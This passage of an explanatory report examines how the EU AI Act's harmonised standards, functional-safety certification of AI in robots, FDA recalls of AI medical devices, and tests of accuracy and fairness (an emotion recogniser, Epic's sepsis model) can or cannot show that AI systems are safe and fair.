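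The contrast is not absolute, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies. A company that follows the standard conscientiously will therefore consider the nurses. But it decides which of the standard's listed controls it needs, and may omit others if it justifies doing so. The Act leaves less to the company's judgement, because the Act's requirements apply whether or not they fit the company's aims.

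An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a provider the presumption of conformity, but the provider doesn't have to start again to meet EN 18286. Its draft includes a table of corresponding clauses, and a company can build one set of procedures to meet both standards. For the personnel manager, the certificate is modest evidence that the supplier is organised. EN 18286 is closer to the law and requires the provider to state which AI systems its quality management system covers, so the manager can at least check whether the CV tool is one of them.

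### The standards that are still missing

The standards that would give the manager more information about the tool itself are further behind. CEN and CENELEC had hoped to have the key ones available by the end of 2026.

| Subject | Document | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | In effect as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft for enquiry, May 2026 |
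| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, in a Slovenian edition dated July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, in a Slovenian edition dated July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Not cited when EN 18286 became the first |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Not cited when EN 18286 became the first |

The "pr" in these numbers marks a draft. CEN-CENELEC's drafts are *AI Risk Management* (2026) on risk, the first part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity.

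EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to publication in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk standard would be published there around May 2027 and the other two around July, a few months before the rules for hiring tools start to apply in December. This is a rough guess, and the quality management standard may have been easier to write, since committees have written standards of that type for decades and nobody has much practice writing one on bias.

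The Commission could adopt common specifications as a fallback. It said in its February reply that it had no plans to do so, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would help a company decide what to do, but would not give it a presumption of conformity.

For a hiring tool, the last two standards in the table matter most. Until the Commission cites them, the company can call its handling of bias careful or thorough, but it has no harmonised standard on bias to rely on.

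### How the risk draft deals with fundamental rights

Product safety engineers have traditionally defined harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. The drafters of the risk standard added interference with fundamental rights that EU law protects, such as privacy and non-discrimination. *Artificial Intelligence* borrows several of their definitions from an early draft. A note in the quality management draft adds that harm can be psychological, societal or economic. An affected person is anyone on whom the system has a direct or indirect impact, including through misuse the provider could reasonably foresee.

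Under these broad definitions, a nurse who loses a job offer because the tool misread her CV would count as an affected person, and her children might too.

The definition applies the engineers' formula for risk, a combination of probability and severity, to rights, but does not require a number. When judging severity, a provider should consider the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether it can be remedied, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk.

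The formula works well for a robot arm. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails and how badly the arm would injure a hand, and they broadly agree that a crushed hand is worse than a bruise. Rights are harder to handle this way, partly because interfering with them is sometimes lawful. An employer may have good reason to record who enters the hospital pharmacy but not who visits the toilets. The two cases differ in their justification, which is not a matter of probability or severity.

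Two honest companies could therefore assess the same hiring tool, disagree about how severe a wrongful rejection is, and both follow the definition. The Commission's checklist favours wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. To meet that criterion in its wording on rights, the committee would have to make some of the choices itself, such as how much worse a tool may perform for older applicants if it makes fewer errors overall. Critics say a technical committee should not make such choices.

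### Should technical committees settle questions of rights?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius expected standards bodies to do much of the real rule-making, because companies would follow the standards and seldom go back to the general wording of the law. Those bodies had little experience of fundamental rights, and groups with that experience often lacked the money and technical staff to take part.

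Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, took a related complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry, sets out the main points. The group complained that the public could not find out who sat on JTC 21 or whom they worked for, and could not read the minutes. It also believed that large technology companies dominated the committee. It wanted members' affiliations published, consultants required to name their clients, and rules on balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

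In the same letter, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted a central part of the critics' case. The Commission had asked for standards that would reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how people should design and use high-risk AI.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor work on them in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. Standards bodies had usually sold them, so people had to pay to read part of the law.

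The European Commission replied that it already controls the process because it writes the request, watches the drafting, reviews the result and can refuse to cite it. It said it does not interfere with technical content because standardisation is private and works by consensus. It also defended keeping drafts and minutes secret. It argued that the 2024 judgment does not apply to them, since a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

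That reading of the judgment may well be right, but it is a less convincing reason to keep the minutes closed. People can read the text during the public enquiry, but only the minutes would show that a clause on consulting workers had been compulsory in March and optional by June, and who had asked for the change. It is more useful to learn this before the text becomes law.

The Commission relied on a March 2025 questionnaire from JTC 21's inclusiveness group for the mix of experts. According to it, more than half were from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were independents. If that is accurate, the claim that industry has a numerical majority looks wrong. But outsiders can't check the figure, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" could also include both a retired engineer with no ties to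 anyone and a consultant whose largest client sells hiring software, which is why the complainants wanted clients named. And a count of members is little help in working out who has the time to write the text.

The Commission also rejected borrowing its expert groups' rules. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so the rule would exclude engineers from companies that make AI systems. This is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts of interest but not to disclosure, since an engineer can say who employs them and carry on drafting.

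Groups outside industry have had more influence than critics suggest. EU law provides for four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standardisation, and the Commission funds them. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation has chaired the inclusiveness group from the start. ANEC, the consumers' organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

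Their resources are small, however. The trade unions' annual grant averages €366,000 and has to cover standards of every kind, while ANEC receives €1.37 million. An organisation with a budget of this size can send someone to the meetings on hiring tools, but can't match the number of specialists a large software company could assign.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied by the Commission's reply. In April 2026, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The inquiry closed on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps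 to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards. She also encouraged it to press those bodies to be more open, and suggested how.

This clears the Commission of bad administration but leaves open whether a technical committee should decide how much unequal treatment a hiring tool may produce.

The critics are probably right that a standards committee isn't the right body to decide what level of harm is acceptable. But if the committee leaves that decision open, each provider makes it alone, in a file that outsiders seldom see. A committee that includes trade unions and consumer groups is better than that. It may be best for standards to specify what a company must measure, record and disclose, and for legislators and courts to decide what level is acceptable. Companies would then get less certainty from a standard, and a certificate would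 prove less, but people would be less likely to mistake a political judgement for a technical finding.

### The option to skip the final vote

The argument about who takes part sharpened in October 2025, when the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the late standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.

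The boards also allowed the formal vote to be dropped if the enquiry went well. JTC 21 would then publish the standard and deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

CEN-CENELEC defends the measures as exceptional and temporary. It points out that the enquiry stays open to everyone with an interest, and that the boards consulted organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. Waiting would also have left companies to prepare for the Act without standards.

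The order of events is still a problem. Suppose a disability organisation points out during the enquiry that a clause on testing overlooks applicants who use screen readers. Even if everyone on the committee agreed, the Commission could still cite the uncorrected version unless it caught the mistake in its own review. Companies would then have a presumption of conformity based on a clause the committee already planned to fix. The correction might take a few months, or several years if the next version ran as late as this one.

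EN 18286 does not seem to have skipped the formal approval vote, because the catalogue entry for *Artificial Intelligence* records one that closed on 11 June 2026. The option to skip it matters for the standards still in draft, which include those that deal most directly with rights.

The Commission has since proposed wider changes to European standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the aims as a faster system and better representation of smaller companies. The software company might welcome both, but neither would let a rejected nurse find out who drafted the clause on bias.

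## Can certification show that a product containing AI is physically safe?

Certifiers have more practice with physical injury than with any other kind of harm. For example, a factory might use a camera system to stop a robot arm when someone comes too near. It is easy to name the hazard (the arm might hit a person) and to define failure (a person was within reach and the arm did not stop in time). The factory can count how often people walk up to the arm, and if the arm breaks someone's wrist, investigators can usually trace the injury back to it.

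Whether a certifier can show that a robot arm is safe depends mostly on the AI's role in protecting people. The evidence can be very good if a light curtain and a power switch protect people whatever the AI does, but it is much weaker if their safety depends on the AI recognising them.

### From a list of hazards to a target failure rate

For machines, the work starts with ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment. The manufacturer describes who will use the machine, where and how, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then estimates, for each hazard, how severe an injury could be and how likely it is. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), a student project at Chalmers University of Technology, rates each hazard on four scales: severity, frequency, probability and the person's chance of avoiding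 harm.

The maker then reduces the risks in a fixed order. It first removes what risk it can through the design, for example by using a weaker motor, then adds guards, and only then relies on warnings and training. Warnings come late in the order because a tired worker can ignore them, while a weaker motor limits the machine's force whatever the worker does. The maker repeats the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

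ISO 14971 applies similar reasoning to medical devices, where the hazard may be wrong information. A stroke detector has no moving parts, but it can still harm a patient by missing a stroke and delaying treatment. The standard also requires the maker to weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit and to keep collecting evidence after sale.

A hazard has to be identified before anyone can reduce it. For example, a robot arm that never touches anyone may still set a pace that injures the shoulders of the people packing beside it. Testing the arm's brakes would not reveal this hazard.

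Engineers set a target failure rate for each safety function a machine relies on, such as stopping a robot arm when a person enters. ISO 13849 expresses this target as a performance level from a to e, and IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, expresses it as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. In both, a higher level allows fewer dangerous failures per hour. The 2025 edition of the robot standard, ISO 10218, sets the level partly by class of robot, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

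In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) give a worked example from their employer, Siemens, for an ordinary emergency stop. The button and its wiring contribute 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller contributes 5.0, and the two heavy switches that cut the power contribute 1.5. The total of about 7.4 is well within the limit for level e, the strictest level.

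Engineers calculate how often an emergency stop will fail dangerously, instead of running one for a billion hours. They know how many operations its two switches survive, what share of switch failures is dangerous, and what share of those the self-checks catch (at least 99% in this example). They also allow for a single cause disabling both switches, then add up the parts' failure rates.

This works because switches wear out, and manufacturers have tested many of them to failure. A neural network doesn't wear out, but if it misses a worker in a dark jacket against a dark shelf, it will probably miss the same image every time, in every copy sold. Engineers call this a systematic fault. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that IEC 61508 and its related standards set a maximum probability for random faults but prescribe methods for avoiding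 systematic ones. So a SIL rating on a product that contains software is not a measured failure rate for the software.

Those methods assume that someone can specify what the software should do. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the machine standards for a camera system like the one above. Their risk assessment sensibly required that a forceful collision between the arm and a worker be improbable. They divided this requirement into goals for the guards and the software, but found it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the network.

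The standards were little help, since they mostly apply the same requirements to AI as to other software. A deeper difficulty is that people use machine learning for tasks they can't specify exactly, such as deciding which patterns of pixels show a human being, so an assessor has no complete specification to check the network against.

### How much testing would be enough?

The maker could instead test the whole system, without examining how it works inside, until the results are convincing. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of this kind, according to *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022).

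If dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 ÷ n, or about 3/n. To lower the bound to one dangerous failure per million hours, the maker needs about three million hours without such a failure, which would take a single machine running continuously about 340 years.

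| IEC 61508 level | Nearest ISO 13849 level | Dangerous failures must stay below | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | b or c | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | d | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | e | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |

A large maker could instead run a thousand machines for 125 days, provided they all use the same software in conditions like those its customers face. But a single dangerous failure would raise the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the maker would need 4.7 million hours in total. If the maker fixed the fault, strictly speaking it would have to start the test again, because the fixed software would be a different program.

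The bound on a program's failure rate matters more than the observed rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of a program with an estimated failure rate of 0.003 and a limit of 0.001. If the estimate came from three failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0006 to 0.009, so the program might be within the limit even though the estimate is above it.

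Hours can also be the wrong thing to count, because an arm that runs all night in an empty hall builds up a clean record without ever having to detect anyone. For an emergency system, it makes more sense to count demands, the occasions on which it had to act. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that the target for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was one failure in 10,000 demands. By the arithmetic above, 30,000 failure-free demands would support that target with 95% confidence and 46,000 would support it with 99%, and engineers can simulate that many.

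It is harder to show that the robot arm is safe. If people approach it ten times an hour and every miss is dangerous, the camera must miss fewer than one approach in ten million to stay below one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show this, the maker would have to test 30 million approaches without a miss. The best version of the students' system at Chalmers, which used a camera to decide who could enter a hazardous area, was right 97% of the time in a controlled setting. A commercial product should do better, and wrongly turning away an authorised worker is not dangerous, but 97% accuracy is still very far from one miss in ten million.

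In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to test aircraft software against a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. For a flight computer that reads ten inputs a second, the expected test time was more than a million years. A system with one input a month would need only 16 days, because testers can run its inputs much faster than they arrive in real life. Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. For the six programs they examined, finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

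Computers can now simulate workers approaching a robot arm millions of times, so the main doubt is no longer the number of tests but their realism. The maker has to show that a simulated worker in a dark jacket is as hard to see as a real one. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest", and this still seems right for a camera that has to recognise people.

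### Building limits around the learned part

Certifiers prefer designs in which nobody's safety depends on the AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI used inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. An assessor can assess the conventional functions in the usual way.

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an AI-controlled robot arm that works close to people. The developers worried that it might move unexpectedly when the camera captured something unfamiliar, especially in poor light. They gave the network more varied training images and had the system flag low-confidence predictions before they became commands. They also limited the arm's speed, marked out separate zones and trained the operators. If all of that fails, an emergency-stop circuit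 outside the AI halts the arm. An assessor can measure the arm's speed and stopping time without evaluating the network.

Another approach pairs the AI with a simpler program that watches it and switches the machine to a safe state when something looks wrong. According to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), the car industry's safety standard may require a lower level of verification for the simpler program than for the function it watches.

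This is good engineering and probably protects better than any affordable amount of testing, but it rests on some assumptions that a buyer should know about.

One assumption is that the backups fail independently. Suppose two cameras each miss one person in a thousand. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same person one time in a million. If a tenth of their mistakes have a common cause, as the Siemens example assumes, both will miss about one person in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Nobody knows what fraction to assume for two networks trained on similar pictures. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to separately written versions of a program, arguing that no feasible experiment could show that such versions fail independently at the very low rates required.

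Designers also have to assume how fast people move. Kurzidem and colleagues specify a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a hand speed of 2 metres per second. These figures are reasonable for trained staff, but someone who runs to catch a falling box may move faster.

The most basic assumption, that stopping is safe, does not hold for a walking humanoid robot. A conventional arm stays where it is when it loses power, but a humanoid falls over, possibly onto the person it was supposed to avoid. Its safe state is standing still in balance, which requires its control software to keep working. Ding and colleagues built a conventional safety system around a humanoid that carries small cubes between workstations. They could assess everything up to the moment the stop command leaves the controller. After that, safety depended on the robot's own balancing software instead of a pair of switches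 with a known failure rate, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software.

Ding and colleagues cut the robot's communications twelve times, and each time it came to a stable stop within 1.3 seconds. This result is encouraging, but at 95% confidence it is still compatible with the robot falling in as many as about one stop in five. They put the worst-case response time at about 1.1 seconds, long enough for a person at walking speed to cover nearly 1.8 metres, which is more than the width of the robot's work area. They do not claim that the complete system meets any certified level.

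Companies also face commercial pressure to give the AI more of the safety work. A light curtain can't distinguish a worker from a delivery vehicle, so the arm stops for both. Kurzidem and colleagues wanted a network so that the arm could keep moving when a vehicle passed. The factory gains output, but it no longer has a barrier that works even when the AI is wrong.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory where a neural network monitors the area around a robot and slows or stops the robot if it detects that something has entered. The developers call this safety monitor a research prototype, not a certified system.

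Invanta's announcement *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) reports a SIL 1 certificate for a camera sensor that stops machinery when it detects a person, and calls it the first of its kind in the world. For a function in constant use, SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about one every eleven years. The 2011 edition of the robot standard generally expected performance level d, which allows only a tenth of that failure rate.

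More certificates of this kind are likely. The Danish Technological Institute is one of the few organisations in Europe approved to examine machines whose safety functions use self-evolving AI, according to its *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*. Assessors will have to work without detailed standards for a while. ISO and IEC are preparing a fuller specification on AI and functional safety, but the part with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026.

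For the robot arm, a certifier could truthfully state that the arm stops within a measured time, that the safety system's hardware has a calculated failure rate below a named limit, and that the camera detected people in a stated number of tests under listed conditions. The certifier could truthfully state that the camera's network fails only once in a million hours only if someone had tested it for three million hours.

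### What happened to AI medical devices after clearance

Medical devices provide the best record of how AI products perform after an official assessment. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI devices through its 510(k) procedure. The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and usually doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients.

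*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls of 60 devices, about 6% of the sample. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls and physical hazards for only 14. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

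The high number of early recalls suggests that the devices already had faults when the FDA cleared them. But timing may explain part of the difference, because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared in 2023 had not had time for a late recall by the end of 2024.

Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective studies, which follow new patients, or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Their figures give little reason to prefer prospective studies, because recalled devices with prospective validation averaged 2.0 recalls each and those validated on old data averaged 1.9.

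Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors pressure these companies to launch faster. Another possibility is that these companies sell more units, so more hospitals can notice a fault.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. Later research using different methods found similar recall rates.

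*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2026) followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but the gap shrank once the analysis allowed for other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, the paper's model put the risk of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely.

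Whether the product included hardware was a stronger predictor of recall. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of the stand-alone programs.

A recall of an AI-enabled medical device may have nothing to do with its AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices, 40 of which had been recalled a total of 113 times. About three-quarters of the recalls involved software, including wrong doses and flipped images. Others involved a cracking probe handle, a faulty lock, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls, so a count of recalls can depend heavily on a few products.

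Ren and colleagues found that the most common problems among recalled devices concerned how they were used, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected. An assessor who examines only the product would have difficulty catching these problems.

The recall rate could be higher or lower than the share of devices that the FDA should not have cleared. A fault may arise in manufacturing after a sound assessment. A maker can also deceive its assessor, as the French company PIP did when it hid the industrial silicone in its breast implants. And a recall is partly a success, because someone noticed the problem and acted.

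Many failures never lead to a recall. If a program misses a small tumour and the radiologist does too, the hospital may never connect the later diagnosis with the software. Lee and colleagues could not count software fixes that the maker didn't label as recalls. Injury reports have similar gaps. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, but nobody knows how many patients the devices had examined. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of the evidence, concludes that such reports show AI devices can be involved in harm but don't give a reliable rate.

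Studies of patients would fill some of this gap, but there are very few. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials measured what patients care about most, such as survival or serious illness. The search may have missed some trials, but patient studies would still be rare unless it missed hundreds.

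The American record is therefore fair evidence that clearance by equivalence lets some faulty products through, but it does not reliably show how often AI devices hurt people. It is also only a rough guide to Europe, where notified bodies follow a different procedure. Whether the European procedure catches more faults is unknown, because all three recall studies started from the FDA's list.

### The shortage of time before August 2028

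European assessors doubt they will be ready. Team-NB complained in 2026 that legislators had let almost two years pass largely unused and then postponed the deadline for AI devices by only one year, to August 2028. If designation begins in early 2027, about a year and a half will remain to designate assessors and assess devices.

The lack of harmonised standards makes this worse, because assessors have to work out for each device what evidence is sufficient. Team-NB expects bottlenecks near the deadline, differences between countries and, if policy doesn't change, "a failed implementation of the AI Act" for medical devices.

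The July amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), should help a little. A notified body can reuse documents from earlier designations and, if a product law allows it, apply once under both that law and the AI Act. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where a product law already gives equal protection. But the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which requirements, so the maker of a stroke detector may have only a year's notice of what its assessor will check.

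## What can tests establish about accuracy, robustness and fairness?

Testers can measure an AI system's accuracy (how often its answers are right), robustness (how well it copes with unusual or poor-quality input) and fairness (how its results compare between groups of people). They usually report these as percentages. Each percentage depends on the measure, the data, the threshold and the people included in the test, and changing any of these can turn a pass into a fail.

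### An emotion recogniser passes its assessment

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed the software behind an art installation called RIOT. A visitor stands in front of a film while a webcam records their face. A neural network labels the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the plot changes to match. They followed a six-topic catalogue, similar to a detailed questionnaire, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. For lack of time, they dealt only with reliability and fairness, although they had rated other topics as medium risk too.

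The first version of the software failed. Autischer and colleagues then built a larger network, trained it on more photographs, and added labels for gender, race and age so they could compare groups. The new version passed on both topics.

| Result | First version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass mark 60%) | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in its answers | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy on blurred photographs | Not reported | 54.89% |
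| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.85 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 45.61% |

This was not the assessment that the AI Act requires, as Autischer and colleagues make clear. The Act lists emotion recognition under biometrics, so for now a maker would need a notified body. (At work and in schools the EU has banned it, except for medical or safety purposes.)

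### What the accuracy figure hid

The documents for the first version gave its accuracy as about 54%, which is mediocre but well above the 25% expected from random guessing. When Autischer and colleagues ran the network, its confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to the label it chose, was only about 27%. The minimum with four labels is 25%, so the network rated its chosen label as barely more probable than the alternatives, even when it was right.

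Someone who read only the documents would have missed this. Under internal control, a company could overlook a similar weakness in its hiring tool if its tests measured only accuracy.

Confidence is only useful if it matches accuracy, so the rise in confidence to 78.7%, which Autischer and colleagues count as an improvement, may not be one. If the confidence and accuracy figures are averages over the same photographs, the new version is about 79% confident but right 68% of the time, so it has gone from underconfident to overconfident. That would matter if a company had staff review only low-confidence answers, because too many wrong answers would go unreviewed.

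### Different photographs give different scores

Accuracy rose from 53.88% to 68.19% partly because the test photographs changed. The first version scored 51.29% on one collection of photographs and 60.80% on another, so it would have passed if tested only on the second. For the new version, Autischer and colleagues added a third collection and halved the number of calm faces. The new network is probably better, but only a test of both versions on the same photographs would show by how much.

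Autischer and colleagues tested robustness by darkening the photographs, adding noise or covering part of the head. Accuracy stayed above 66% except on blurred images. They find the lower score acceptable because the people running the installation can keep the camera in focus. That is reasonable in a gallery but would be less so with a cheap camera in a busy corridor. The researchers also used blocks and bars to imitate hijabs, caps and headbands. The network performed well with those shapes, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a test on people wearing real headscarves.

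### Who set the pass mark?

Autischer and colleagues give no reason for the 60% pass mark. They could have chosen 70%, and the new version would have failed. The right mark depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the software misreads a visitor's face, the film takes an odd turn, so one wrong answer in three may be tolerable. That would be far too many for a clinic trying to identify frightened patients.

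There is also no set limit for differences in accuracy between groups. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for African-American faces. Autischer and colleagues call this gap acceptable without saying how large a gap they would have rejected. When developers assess their own system, their judgement is much more convincing if they write down the limit before testing.

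The group labels add some error, because Autischer and colleagues used software to estimate each person's race, gender and age from the photograph. They also compared only one characteristic at a time, so the averages for race, gender and age could all look acceptable despite a serious problem for older Asian women, for example.

### How much can a small group show?

For people aged 70 or over, the new version was right only 45.61% of the time, compared with more than 68% for everyone younger. Autischer and colleagues set this result aside because they could not find more photographs of older people to train on and older people were not the installation's main audience. They add that anyone using the system elsewhere would have to solve the problem before certification.

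This decision is defensible given the installation's intended purpose. But Autischer and colleagues also conclude that the gaps are acceptable across all tested categories, which is true only if age is not counted. An accurate certificate would state that the pass applies to people under 70.

The number of older faces tested was not reported. The smallest sample that gives an accuracy of 45.61% is 57 faces, with 26 correct answers. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured share and n is the number of cases. For 26 out of 57, the margin is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy could be from about 33% to 59%. Halving the margin takes four times as many faces, and a margin of 3 points would take about 1,060.

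Even the top of that range is below the pass mark, so 57 faces would be enough to conclude that the software does badly with older people. *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* compared four systems, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, and all four also had their lowest accuracy on older adults, which makes a fluke even less likely.

A small sample is much worse at showing that a system treats a group well than at showing that it treats the group badly. If the software had been right for 65% of 57 older faces, the plausible range for its true accuracy would be about 53% to 77%, which is too wide to distinguish a 15-point disadvantage from none. A company that tests its hiring tool on 57 older applicants and reports "no significant difference" may therefore have shown very little, so buyers should ask how many people in each group were tested.

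### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

An emotion recogniser counts as correct when its label matches the one supplied with the photograph. That label describes the person's expression, not what they felt. A nurse may feel afraid but look calm while dealing with a frightening patient, and software that labels the photograph "calm" would still count as correct.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is named after. Autischer and colleagues tested how well software sorts pictures of facial expressions. Even 100% accuracy on a larger sample would not establish that faces reveal emotions.

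The CV tool has the same problem. If the company tests it against the decisions of past recruiters, a high score means its choices match theirs. It may also have learned their habit of passing over nurses with employment gaps. To find out whether it picks good nurses, someone would have to define a good nurse and spend a year or two tracking how the people hired perform.

### Does the result carry over to another hospital?

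Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good case for studying what tests can establish because outsiders have tested it repeatedly. Epic, which makes hospital record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score passes a cut-off.

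In 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported results for 38,455 hospital stays. Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reported that, at the standard settings, the model caught 33% of cases among admitted patients and only 12% of its alerts were right.

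Construct validity was part of the problem. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. These codes record what a hospital charged for, and the researchers thought them too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version did better than the old one in all four, and its AUC was in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

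| Health system | AUC | Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A good result can therefore carry over, at least after local adjustment, but the cut-off does not. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. A certificate could truthfully state the AUC at these four places, but a single recommended cut-off would be wrong for many hospitals.

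Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive, which is more common in some hospitals than in others. It also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that period, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the test. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases.

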